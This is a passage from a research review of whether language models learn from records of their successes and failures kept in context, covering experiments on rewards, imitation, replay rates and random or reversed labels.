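Other studies also find poor exploration. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 models clearly beat random choice when the same option was always best, but barely matched it when the best option depended on the input, as it does in Banking77. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) summarises earlier work that attributes poor exploration to models favouring actions that appear often in the prompt and settling too early on whatever has worked best so far.

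The success-only runs also show that exploration matters. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, did poorly when the prompt contained every success and much better when it contained a random tenth of them. Neither prompt included failures, so the variety from random sampling must have made the difference.

But poor exploration doesn't explain why failures lower scores when there is enough variety. Stochastic draws its examples at random whether or not they include failures, and including them still lowered Llama's score by 20 points on Banking77 and 23 on CLINC150. In the Naive columns, the high temperature was enough for Naive to learn from successes alone, but adding failures nearly eliminated the improvement.

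Poor exploration may itself result from copying. If a label becomes more likely each time it appears in the prompt, a model that happens to give it often will give it more and more often. This can happen even without failures, as it did with Phi. To save computation, Monea and colleagues kept eight success-only prompts that grew over time and chose one at random for each question. On Banking77, Llama had to process about 0.5 million tokens this way, instead of the 102 million that Stochastic needs for its fresh prompts. With Phi, however, one of the eight prompts became biased towards a single label. The bias spread to the other prompts because whenever that label happened to be right, the program saved another example of it. Phi's performance collapsed, but it learned normally with 32 or more prompts.

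The other explanation is that models can't use a negative verdict without reasoning about it. Monea and colleagues suggest this because some earlier studies, in which models explicitly analysed their mistakes, found that the models learned from them. Their own models wrote only a label, so they had no chance to do this analysis. The experiment can't confirm the explanation, though, because it doesn't compare a model that reasons about its mistakes with one that doesn't.

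A model may also need to be good at a task before it can learn from failures. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that updating a model's weights by training on failures alone clearly improves models that are already strong in a domain, but doesn't noticeably improve models that are weak in it. Llama was weak on Banking77, where it started at 17%. It's unclear whether the same holds for failures in a prompt, and the TREC results give some reason to doubt it, because Llama started at nearly 50% there and still got worse.

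### Success filtering and newer models

Success filtering is already common in practice. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) compares its own memory system with existing ones, and in those it adds an entry only after a successful attempt. Filtering needs only a reliable signal of success, such as a thumbs-up button, and it also works with stronger models than those in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues' success-only memory raised GPT-4o from 70.6% to 92.0% on medical diagnosis. They didn't test GPT-4o with its failures included, so this result doesn't show whether the asymmetry shrinks in a stronger model.

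No one seems to have rerun the full set of conditions on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a smaller test by Kwon and colleagues on two sets of programming problems. They filled the prompt with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring earlier attempts, and the highest-scoring ones gave better results. The task repeats in this test, so the advantage isn't limited to streams of new questions. But the test has no condition that adds low-scoring attempts while keeping the number of high-scoring ones the same, so it can't separate the benefit of good attempts from the harm of bad ones.

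Research on agent memory suggests the same thing, though with less control over the causes. *Evo-Memory* (2025) stored successes and failures together for agents running on Claude and Gemini models in simulated households and science experiments. Simple memory methods got notably worse, while methods that revise what they store held up. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent that kept adding experience from both successes and failures improved at first, then declined until it was worse than an agent with no memory. Its memory grew throughout, so the decline could be due to the memory's size as much as to the failures.

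*MAGE* (2026) removed the successes instead. Its agents normally receive both their own successful attempts and a teacher model's corrections of their failures. Without the successful attempts, they did worse on all five reasoning benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their average score fell from 88.2% to 80.4%, but the size of this drop is uncertain because results without the successes varied by about 13 points between runs.

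One recent result goes against the pattern. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents whose set of tools keeps changing. Agents with success-only memories and agents with failure-only memories both completed 34.4% of tasks, compared with 30.2% for agents with no memory. Tool use may make failures easier to learn from, because a failed call often returns an error message that shows what to change, whereas Llama was told only that "verify top up" was wrong.

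## Changing the rewards while keeping the attempts

In the runs by Monea and colleagues, changing the rewards also changed which attempts appeared in later prompts. To measure the effect of the rewards alone, an experimenter has to keep the same attempts in the prompt and change only the rewards.

Two groups have changed the rewards on tasks that a model retries many times and reached opposite conclusions. Song and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that language models do reinforcement learning in context and learn from failures as well as successes. Kwon and colleagues argue that models mostly imitate the attempts they see.

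### The evidence that models use the reward

In each prompt, Song and colleagues add an instruction to the record of all earlier attempts and their rewards. The instruction is either "exploration", to write a response completely different from all the earlier ones, or "exploitation", to write one that earns a higher reward. The main version alternates between the two, and in another version the model chooses.

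In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 solved 6% of 100 problems in a single attempt. Best-of-N sampling, which makes many independent attempts and keeps the best, solved 49% using a checker that recognises correct answers. When its prompt included the record of attempts and rewards, the model solved 90% within 50 attempts, or 84% when it chose its own instruction.

These figures are running maxima, so a problem counts as solved once any attempt at it is right. A running maximum can't fall, and it can rise without any learning, as it did from 6% to 49% with resampling. The gap between 49% and 90% still needs explaining.

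That gap is better evidence for learning from failures than it first appears. A problem counts as solved from its first correct solution, so the model must have solved the extra problems from prompts in which all its earlier attempts at them had failed. The only correct solutions in those prompts were five worked examples with other numbers.

Those failures were unusually informative, though, because a score follows each step. In one of the paper's examples, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model adds 9 and 10 to get 19, then subtracts 13 to get 6, and each step scores 3, the maximum. It then adds 6 and 4 to get 10, which scores 0. Multiplying 6 by 4 instead would have given 24. A model could solve this problem by copying the two high-scoring steps and trying something else for the third. So the failed attempts may have helped because they contained successful steps, and the result doesn't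 show whether the model learned anything from the steps that scored 0.

Song and colleagues also ran ablations, repeating the experiment with one part removed or changed. Performance dropped when they set every reward to 0. It also dropped when they gave the model only the exploration instruction and no rewards, which suggests that variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. With rewards and only the exploitation instruction, the model performed about as well as with the full method.

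Neither of the ablations that remove the reward isolates its effect. The exploration-only run also drops the instruction to aim for a higher reward. The other ablation sets every reward to 0, which in the Game of 24 means that 24 is out of reach, so even good steps are labeled as failures. The main plots of the ablations show running maxima, with the raw curves in an appendix. More importantly for the asymmetry, no condition shows the model only its failures or only its successes, so the ablations can show that rewards matter but not how much of the benefit comes from the failures.

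In another test, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's words that appear in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. When the prompt included its earlier attempts and their rewards, the model kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

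A model that imitated earlier attempts and ignored their rewards would have no obvious way to find the right words, so this is good evidence that the reward contributes something. But recall doesn't penalize extra words, so a model can also raise its score by writing more. The test compares the method with other ways of searching and revising, but doesn't include a comparison with the same attempts under false rewards.

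Finally, Song and colleagues measured the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. For 100 writing tasks, they put five earlier attempts in the prompt and randomly gave each a reward of 1 or 10. They then compared each head's attention with its attention when every reward was 1. The difference was statistically significant for 597 of the 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of those 597 heads, 249 attended more to attempts labelled 10, and 348 attended more to attempts labelled 1.

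Because the labels were random, the heads must have responded to the number rather than the quality of the writing. Song and colleagues take the 348 heads as a sign of learning from failures. However, a model has to attend to a failed attempt whether it is copying it or avoiding it. The heads show that the reward affects the model's processing, but they don't show whether a low reward makes the model less likely to repeat an attempt.

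### False rewards on programs and science tasks

Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly by replacing it with false values. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short Python programming tasks, and ScienceWorld is the simulation of school science that Song and colleagues also used. The model attempted each programming task 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times. On the programming tasks, each prompt contained at most ten randomly chosen earlier attempts.

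In four versions of each run, the prompt gave true rewards, flipped rewards, random rewards or no rewards. With flipped rewards, a program that passes 80% of its tests appears with a score of 20%. In a fifth version, the model made fresh attempts with no record of earlier ones.

If a model relies on the rewards, random rewards should leave it without guidance, and flipped rewards should move it in the wrong direction. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) draws the same distinction for labels in ordinary demonstrations. When the labels are random, the model has to recover the correct rule from elsewhere, whereas flipped labels consistently indicate a different rule.

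With a record of earlier attempts in its context, the model did better than with fresh attempts on all three benchmarks, whether the rewards were true, random, flipped or missing. With random rewards or none, it improved about as much as with true ones. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse than with true ones on the programming tasks but stayed well above the fresh attempts. The ScienceWorld prompt included an instruction to imitate high-scoring behaviour and avoid low-scoring behaviour, so following it with flipped rewards should have made the model worse.

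The table gives the differences in final scores between conditions, compared task by task, with 95% confidence intervals. The differences are in percentage points of tests passed for the programs and points of score for ScienceWorld.

| Benchmark | True rewards compared with | Mean advantage of true rewards | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Random rewards | 0.5 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| HumanEval+ | No rewards | 3.7 | −5.6 to 13.0 |
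| MBPP+ | Random rewards | 2.8 | −4.2 to 9.8 |
| MBPP+ | No rewards | 1.4 | −6.4 to 9.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Random rewards | −0.8 | −9.4 to 7.9 |
| ScienceWorld | No rewards | 2.0 | −6.7 to 10.6 |

All six intervals include zero, so the tests neither detect an effect nor rule one out. True rewards did better in five of the six comparisons, and on HumanEval+ they could raise the score by as much as 13 points over no rewards, which would matter in practice. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that small positive effects remain possible.

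The tests also leave out flipped rewards, which would have been the most informative comparison. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies ordinary reinforcement learning, where models can also improve when the rewards are random. Two versions of the OLMo-2 model trained on the same attempts and random rewards had different results, so the outcome depended partly on the model. Improving under random rewards is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't doing reinforcement learning, while improving under consistently flipped rewards is much harder to explain as reinforcement learning.

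In these runs, the model produced its own record, so the attempts could differ between conditions. Kwon and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by drawing five attempts for each programming task and using the same five in every condition. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 30 problems from each benchmark, for a total of 360 task-model pairs.

A pair counted as reward-sensitive if true rewards gave better results than fresh attempts, random rewards and flipped rewards. Only 14 pairs qualified. Another 133 were reward-agnostic, meaning that true rewards gave better results than fresh attempts but did no better than at least one kind of false reward. The remaining 213 showed no improvement over fresh attempts.

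The count of 14 reward-sensitive pairs is weaker evidence against any use of the reward than it seems, because ties count as reward-agnostic and were probably common. If the rewards had no effect and no scores were equal, true rewards would still beat both kinds of false reward by luck about a third of the time, and more often among pairs where they had already beaten fresh attempts. At least 49 or so of the 147 pairs that improved would then have been reward-sensitive. Since only 14 were, either true rewards did harm or many scores were equal. Equal scores are the more likely explanation, because programs that solve a problem all pass the same tests.

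Ties also make it hard to compare models. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, improved on 23 of its 30 HumanEval+ problems, yet only one counted as reward-sensitive. It may have written a correct program with every version of the prompt, in which case the test could not have detected that it used the rewards. The low count therefore may not mean that reasoning doesn't help a model use rewards.

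When the record instead grows over the run, up to half of the improved tasks on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive by the same classification. Part of this is luck, for the reason above. A growing record can also amplify a small effect, because a slightly better attempt becomes an example for the next one.

Kwon and colleagues' ScienceWorld results are the easiest to compare with those of Song and colleagues, but the two groups presented rewards differently. Song and colleagues show the reward after each action that earned one, while Kwon and colleagues show only the total for the episode. A total of 70 doesn't reveal which actions earned the points. The models also differed in ability. In a related test with a fixed record, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged about −32 points, because a serious mistake can lose 100 points. The weakest method that Song and colleagues tried with GPT-4.1 mini reached an average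 best score of 69. If most of a model's attempts are bad, there are few good ones for accurate rewards to identify. Neither group varied the form of the reward or the model's ability separately, so these explanations are inferences.

### Better attempts and rewards in words

Two smaller experiments by Kwon and colleagues are more informative about the asymmetry than their main results. In one, prompts containing the highest-scoring programs gave better results than prompts containing the lowest-scoring ones. Randomly chosen programs gave worse results than the best ones, but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

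So false rewards hardly affected the model, but it did better when the true rewards determined which attempts it saw. A model that imitates the attempts in its prompt would behave this way, and imitation may also be why success-only prompts work. In the same paper, a low reward only slightly reduced how often the model repeated a failed program, which is consistent with imitation.

The other experiment replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words. Kwon and colleagues divided the range of scores into four equal parts and called them "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Words worked about as well as numbers when the rewards were true, but the model did worse with flipped word rewards, a difference that had not appeared with numbers.

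Part of the insensitivity in the main results therefore seems to come from how the reward is written. To use a score of 20, a model has to know the scale and compare the score with others in the prompt, whereas the word "failure" needs no comparison. Even so, performance under flipped words did not fall steadily from one episode to the next, as would be expected if the model had followed the words and moved towards its worst attempts. The flipped words seem to have affected the model enough to remove some of the benefit, but not enough to make it favour worse attempts.

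This result comes from one model on one benchmark. The improvement came from using both words, so it doesn't show whether "failure" discourages copying or "success" merely encourages it. Testing with only one of the two words could separate these effects.

### Random labels in ordinary in-context learning

Kwon and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier puzzle about demonstrations. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two ways of scoring the possible answers. Random labels typically lowered scores by at most 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

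Demonstrations with only wrong labels often helped nearly as much as correct ones. In three of four comparisons, they gave 92% to 100% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10%, but the model still did better than with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues found that the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

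By analogy, a record of attempts could help by showing what an attempt looks like, whatever its reward. But labels and rewards have different roles. The label in a demonstration is the answer for the model to imitate, while the reward in a record of attempts is an evaluation of an answer the model has already given. Min and colleagues therefore changed the answers when they randomised the labels, whereas Kwon and colleagues changed only the rewards.

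A failure in the bank task is the closer parallel to a random label. The question about changing a PIN, followed by "verify top up", is a demonstration with a wrong label and a warning that it is wrong. Such failures would do little harm if models ignored the labels in demonstrations, even if they ignored the warning too. But if models learn from those labels, the warning has to counteract what they learn from the wrong one.

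Later work shows that models do learn from the labels, though how much depends on the task. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 classification datasets. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels that were wrong, but this ranged from no loss to 0.8 points on a hate-speech dataset. On that dataset, GPT-J did about 80 points worse with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. The original study averaged over datasets, which hides such cases. Models were least sensitive to the labels on tasks they could barely do, where correct labels added little accuracy.

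In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured both a model's accuracy and the probability it gives to the correct label. When a model did better than guessing with correct demonstrations, random labels almost always made it worse. LLaMa-2 70B, the largest model they tested, got worse on all nine tasks. They suggest that the original study missed this because it used only 16 examples and mostly small models, and did not look at probabilities. The harm from random labels grows with the number of examples, which may be relevant to a prompt with more than a thousand episodes.

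Larger models can even learn a reversed rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels in every demonstration, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% of random guessing, so it must have adopted the reversed rule. Training a model to follow instructions made this less likely. The accuracy of Google's original PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-trained versions did not fall below random guessing.

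In models of the size used in most experiments on failures, reversed labels lower accuracy without teaching the new rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B eight demonstrations for classifying film reviews. The model scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with reversed ones, about the same as guessing. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also finds that in-context learning performs very poorly with reversed labels, and that training the weights helps. More examples may also help. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned reversed labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

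Llama 3.1 8B is also the model that did so badly on Banking77 when the prompt included its failures. Eight wrong labels were enough to reduce it to guessing on an easy task, so hundreds could plausibly do harm even with a warning after each one. If larger models learn more from the labels they see, their failures can also harm them more, unless they improve at least as quickly at acting on the warnings.

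### Why reversed rewards look harmful in one study and harmless in the other

On Banking77, Llama fell below its zero-shot accuracy when the prompt contained as many episodes as would fit, with their verdicts reversed. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, found that reversed rewards did almost no harm. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Llama did even worse with no verdicts at all. Most of the drop came from filling the prompt with unfiltered attempts rather than from reversing the verdicts.

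Kwon and colleagues' programming prompts, which contain up to ten attempts drawn at random, are also more like Monea and colleagues' Stochastic procedure. Under that procedure, Llama still performed well above zero-shot when the verdicts were reversed. However, unfiltered attempts improved the programs, while in the bank task they lowered accuracy when they filled the context window. The gap between true and reversed verdicts was also larger under Stochastic than any that Kwon and colleagues saw with numbers.

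The wording of the rewards is the explanation with the most direct support. Monea and colleagues gave the verdicts in words and told the model to use them. Kwon and colleagues normally gave a number, and their programming prompt did not say what to do with it. When they replaced the numbers with words, reversing the rewards did hurt performance. This supports the explanation, but only for ScienceWorld.

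Another likely reason is that the bank task has a new question each time, while Kwon and colleagues' model retries the same task. A label copied from an unrelated question is usually wrong, but a program copied from an earlier try at the same problem is at least an attempt at it, whatever score the prompt gives it. When Kwon and colleagues filled the prompt with attempts at a different task, the average share of tests passed on MBPP+ fell from 25% to 12%. They did not reverse the rewards in that test, so it shows that the attempts have to be relevant, but it is only an inference that relevance makes reversed rewards less harmful.

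It is also an inference that wrong rewards do less harm when the attempts are programs than when they are labels. The label "verify top up" contains no part of the right answer to the PIN question, but a program that fails half its tests may need only one line changed, so a model can copy most of it and still improve. Reversing the reward also changes less for programs, because a program that passes half its tests keeps the same score, while a right-or-wrong verdict always changes to its opposite.

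The number of attempts in the prompt may also matter. The full bank prompts held well over a thousand episodes, while the programming prompts held at most ten attempts. In Monea and colleagues' experiments, a loss under reversed verdicts became a gain when the prompts used a random tenth of the episodes. The temperature also differed, so this comparison only partly tests the explanation.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference. Kwon and colleagues repeated their ScienceWorld runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the bank experiments, and again found that true, flipped and random numbers gave similar results. A more decisive test would have one model retry the same bank questions, give the verdicts in words in some runs and in numbers in others, and reverse the verdicts in half the runs of each kind. This would show whether the wording still matters when the attempts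 are short labels and the model sees the same question again.

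## How often models repeat the attempts they are shown

Kwon and colleagues also tracked individual attempts, which tests imitation more directly than comparing scores. They measured how much more often a model writes a program when its prompt includes that program, and how much this increase depends on the reward shown beside it.

The researchers tested Qwen-3.5-9B on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each problem, the model wrote ten programs independently. The researchers then put all ten in the prompt and tracked the one with the lowest reward (the worst attempt) and the one with the highest (the best attempt).

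### Measuring repetition

The leave-one-out difference compares the log-probability of an attempt $\tau$ when it is in the prompt with its log-probability when only the other nine are:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, C) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, C \setminus \{\tau\}).$$

Here $q$ is the task description with its instructions, and $C$ is the list of ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues average over the program's tokens, so the unit is nats per token. A positive value means that including the attempt in the prompt makes the model more likely to write it. Gumaan's corrective gain uses the opposite sign. The other nine attempts stay in the prompt, so the difference excludes most of the effect that any record of attempts would have, such as showing what a program for this task looks like.

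The replay rate measures how often the programs a model writes repeat attempts from its prompt. The researchers sampled 500 programs per condition and compared each program's syntax tree, which represents its structure but not its layout, with the syntax trees of those attempts.

### Exposure and reward

The model matched one of the ten earlier attempts 16.3% of the time even when its prompt contained none of them, because it tends to write similar programs. When the prompt contained the ten attempts without their rewards, the rate rose to 34.3%. The rate of matching the worst attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and the rate for the best rose from 1.1% to 1.8%.

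The worst attempt also gained more log-probability than the best, 0.416 nats per token against 0.162. That makes each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average, compared with about 1.2 times for the best attempt. This difference may have causes other than a bias toward failures. A program that was already likely has less room to gain. Working solutions to a short problem also tend to look alike, so when the researchers removed the best attempt, a near copy may have remained among the other nine. Still, the model clearly copies both bad and good programs when nothing in its context indicates which are which.

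The table shows what happened when Kwon and colleagues changed the rewards and other features of the prompt. Figures in parentheses are from their appendix, where it differs from the main text.

| Prompt | Leave-one-out difference, worst attempt | Leave-one-out difference, best attempt | Replay rate, worst attempt | Replay rate, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
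| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Tracked attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% (3.6%) | 1.6% (2.4%) |
| All rewards set to 0 | 0.407 | 0.147 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Instruction to try something different | 0.332 | 0.163 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Tracked attempt placed first | 0.482 | 0.203 | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Tracked attempt placed last | 0.466 | 0.239 | 3.2% | 13.2% (14.9%) |
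| Five extra copies of the tracked attempt | 0.433 | 0.250 | 3.5% | 22.8% |

True rewards made the model less likely to repeat the worst attempt and more likely to repeat the best one, as reinforcement learning predicts, and flipping the tracked attempt's reward reversed these effects. But the largest shift from the level without rewards was 0.058 nats, about 14% of the 0.416 nats that came from exposure to the attempt. The model repeated the worst attempt 2.5% of the time even when shown its low reward, more than three times as often as when it saw no record.

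The 14% figure probably understates the role of the reward. The model's baseline is unknown, so a better measure is the gap between a good and a bad verdict on the same attempt. For the worst attempt, the gap is 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114 nats, or 27% of the exposure effect.

The rewards had small but fairly consistent effects on the replay rates, although Kwon and colleagues describe the effects as small and inconsistent in their appendix. The worst attempt's replay rate was between 2.2% and 2.5% whenever its numerical reward was zero or close to it, and between 3.0% and 3.6% when it had no reward, a random one or a flipped one. The best attempt's rate was 3.0% with its true reward and between 1.0% and 2.4% whenever that reward was removed or falsified. Chance accounts for some of the variation within these ranges. When the researchers set the worst attempt's reward to 0, its leave-one-out difference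 stayed the same to four decimal places, so the worst attempts had probably all scored 0 already. The prompts were apparently identical, but the replay rate was 2.2% instead of 2.5%.

These rates show the asymmetry between successes and failures on a small scale. Exposure raised the replay rate of the best attempt by 0.7 points, and the attempt's high reward raised it by another 1.2. Exposure raised the replay rate of the worst attempt by 2.4 points, and the attempt's low reward lowered it by only 0.6. The model behaves like the mixture of reward learner and imitator described earlier, which uses the reward correctly but is still more likely to repeat a mistake after seeing it.

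The disagreement between the two sets of figures affects one of these comparisons. If the appendix is right, the model repeated the best attempt more often when the prompt gave that attempt the worst score (2.4%) than when the prompt gave no scores (1.8%), which a model learning from rewards would not do. The comparison between true and flipped rewards holds with either set of figures.

Writing the rewards as words instead of numbers did not help here. When the worst attempt was labeled "failure", it had a replay rate of 2.9% and a leave-one-out difference of 0.404, both slightly higher than when it was labeled with a number. So the greater sensitivity to words that Kwon and colleagues saw in ScienceWorld may not extend to programs.

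### Position, copies and instructions

Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, and adding five copies raised it to 22.8%. Both changes left the attempt and its reward the same, but they affected the replay rate far more than any change to the rewards did.

Moving the worst attempt to last place or adding five extra copies of it barely changed how often the model repeated it. The rate rose from 2.5% to 3.2% and 3.5% respectively. A model that copied blindly would favour whatever came last or most often, good or bad, so something must make this model less likely to copy failures. It could be the low reward, or the model could recognise a bad program without being told. Kwon and colleagues did not try placing the best attempt last with a false low reward, which would separate these explanations.

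The paper's appendix text attributes the large increases to the worst attempt. This is almost certainly a wording mistake, because the appendix's own table, the main table and the main text all attribute them to the best attempt. The mistake would reverse the practical lesson. According to the tables, models are hardly more likely to copy a failure that appears six times in the prompt than one that appears once, at least for short programs. This is mildly reassuring for people running agents whose logs fill up with the same mistake.

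Labelling every attempt as a failure only slightly reduced how often the model repeated them. With every reward set to 0, about 27% of the model's programs matched one of the ten in the record, compared with 30.5% under true rewards and 16.3% with no record. A reward learner with a sensible baseline would have stayed at 16.3% if given only failures.

An explicit instruction reduced repetition even less. When Kwon and colleagues told the model not to imitate the repeated failures and to "try a meaningfully different direction from the shown history", about 30% of its programs still matched them. The rate stayed above 16.3% unless the raw attempts at the task were replaced with programs for another task or a written summary.

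In other settings, models can avoid repeating earlier answers when asked to. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended prompts, such as a request for a riddle. When GPT-4o answered ten times independently, it gave about three distinct answers on average. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the prompt and asked for a different one each time, the models' answers became about as varied as those of human writers. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found that models gave more diverse responses, of comparable quality, when they generated them one after another with the earlier ones in context.

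A short programming problem may have only a few natural solutions, unlike a riddle, which has many acceptable alternatives. Kwon and colleagues' model also had to return code immediately, so it couldn't first plan a different approach. The failed instruction is therefore better evidence that a model is hard to steer away from its usual program than that models can't avoid copying what they see.

### Shuffled and broken attempts

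The replay rates count only whole programs, but a model can also reuse parts of a program. To find out which parts matter, Kwon and colleagues took ten attempts from the end of a full learning run, corrupted them in three ways, and measured the resulting scores. Shuffling reordered the middle of each attempt but kept its first and last steps. Crossover alternated lines or steps from two attempts. The third method, used only for MBPP+, inserted a random token that broke the program's syntax.

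| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+, share of tests passed | ScienceWorld, points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 25.0% | −32.5 |
| Attempts from a learning run | 24.5% | −42.2 |
| The same, shuffled | 24.3% | −38.6 |
| The same, crossed over | 25.1% | −39.7 |
| The same, with a syntax error | 24.2% | – |
| Attempts at another task | 12.2% | −43.0 |
| Random tokens or actions | 10.2% | −68.2 |

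None of the three kinds of damage lowered the scores, even though most of the crossed-over programs would not run.

This makes literal copying an unlikely explanation for any benefit. If the model had copied the broken programs as often as it copied intact ones in the other experiment, about a third of the time, a third of its output would have failed every test and the average would have dropped from 24.5% to about 16%. The average did not drop, so the model must have mostly written working code from broken examples. The damaged examples still contain the vocabulary of the task: the function's name, the variables, typical lines, and in ScienceWorld the objects and actions that matter. The model apparently uses these and supplies the order and syntax itself.

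Kwon and colleagues conclude that attempts help because of their surface form and their relevance to the task. The evidence for relevance comes mainly from MBPP+. In ScienceWorld, showing attempts at another task gave a score of −43.0, almost the same as showing real attempts from a learning run. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks differ because ScienceWorld tasks share most of their actions, while programs for different problems have little in common. A program for another problem may also do harm, because a model that copies its function name will fail tests that call a different function.

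The comparison also didn't test the model without any attempts in the prompt, so it can't show that broken programs help, only that they do no worse than intact ones. Even intact programs may not have helped much, since in the earlier experiment with five fixed attempts, records with true rewards improved this model's results on only 8 of 30 MBPP+ problems. It is also somewhat unclear what the crossover test mixed. The paper describes it as mixing segments from different tasks, but its printed example mixes two solutions to the same problem, which would preserve far more useful material.

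### Imitating the quality of earlier answers

A model could also imitate the quality of its earlier answers without repeating any of them. Someone reading a transcript full of arithmetic mistakes would expect more mistakes, and language models are trained to make that kind of prediction.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task in which copying an earlier answer doesn't help, because the correct answer keeps changing. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history with a controlled share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They judged only the latest addition, so an error in an old total did not automatically make the new answer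 wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. The history had the same length each time, so prompt length alone can't explain the drop. Larger models showed the same effect. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were almost perfect after an error-free history but got worse with every increase in errors. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, including patterns of mistakes.

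With thinking enabled, however, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these reasoning models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and the program removes their earlier reasoning from the prompt, so each turn starts almost afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, so they seem to have avoided the harm by ignoring their failures, not by learning from them.

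Gemma 3 models still became less accurate after a history with errors, even when they reasoned step by step. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt helped, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

Sinha and colleagues never told the models that the earlier answers were wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested failures that were marked as wrong. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong solutions, and asked them to check each solution before solving the problem again. The problems were competition mathematics, science and code questions, and Game of 24 puzzles.

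Most models did much worse when shown wrong drafts than when shown none. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the Game of 24 fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one set of competition problems. Performance still dropped substantially on most benchmarks when models were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy its answer.

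In the Game of 24, the copying is visible in the structure of the answers. A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote new expressions that kept part of its approach, and these were closer to the draft than the solutions they wrote without seeing it were. This happened even when the prompt had marked the draft as wrong.

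Qwen3 models thus ignored their own wrong answers in the addition task but did much worse when shown wrong drafts in the puzzle. The most likely reason is that addition has a known procedure that the model can rerun, whereas Cheng and colleagues' puzzle prompt made the model work through the draft. A wrong draft for a hard problem also contains plausible steps that may be worth keeping. This is an inference, since no one has run both tasks under the same prompt.

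Cheng and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the model had concluded that the draft was wrong. In these cases, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its usual accuracy. The recovery may be partly an artefact, because models are more likely to recognise a wrong draft when they are already reasoning well.

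The strongest models lost little accuracy when shown one wrong draft. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on the four sets of competition problems, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 4. Gemini's score was close to perfect without a draft, so the problems may have been too easy for a wrong draft to mislead it. GPT-5 was further from a perfect score on one set, yet it scored 76.6% without a draft and 77.7% with one. Models from late 2026 may well be even more robust.

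The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the set where it had done badly, but it became worse at using correct drafts. If the same tendency to follow the prompt helps a model when it is shown successes and hurts it when it is shown failures, suppressing that tendency would reduce both the harm and the benefit.

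### Rejected cheats

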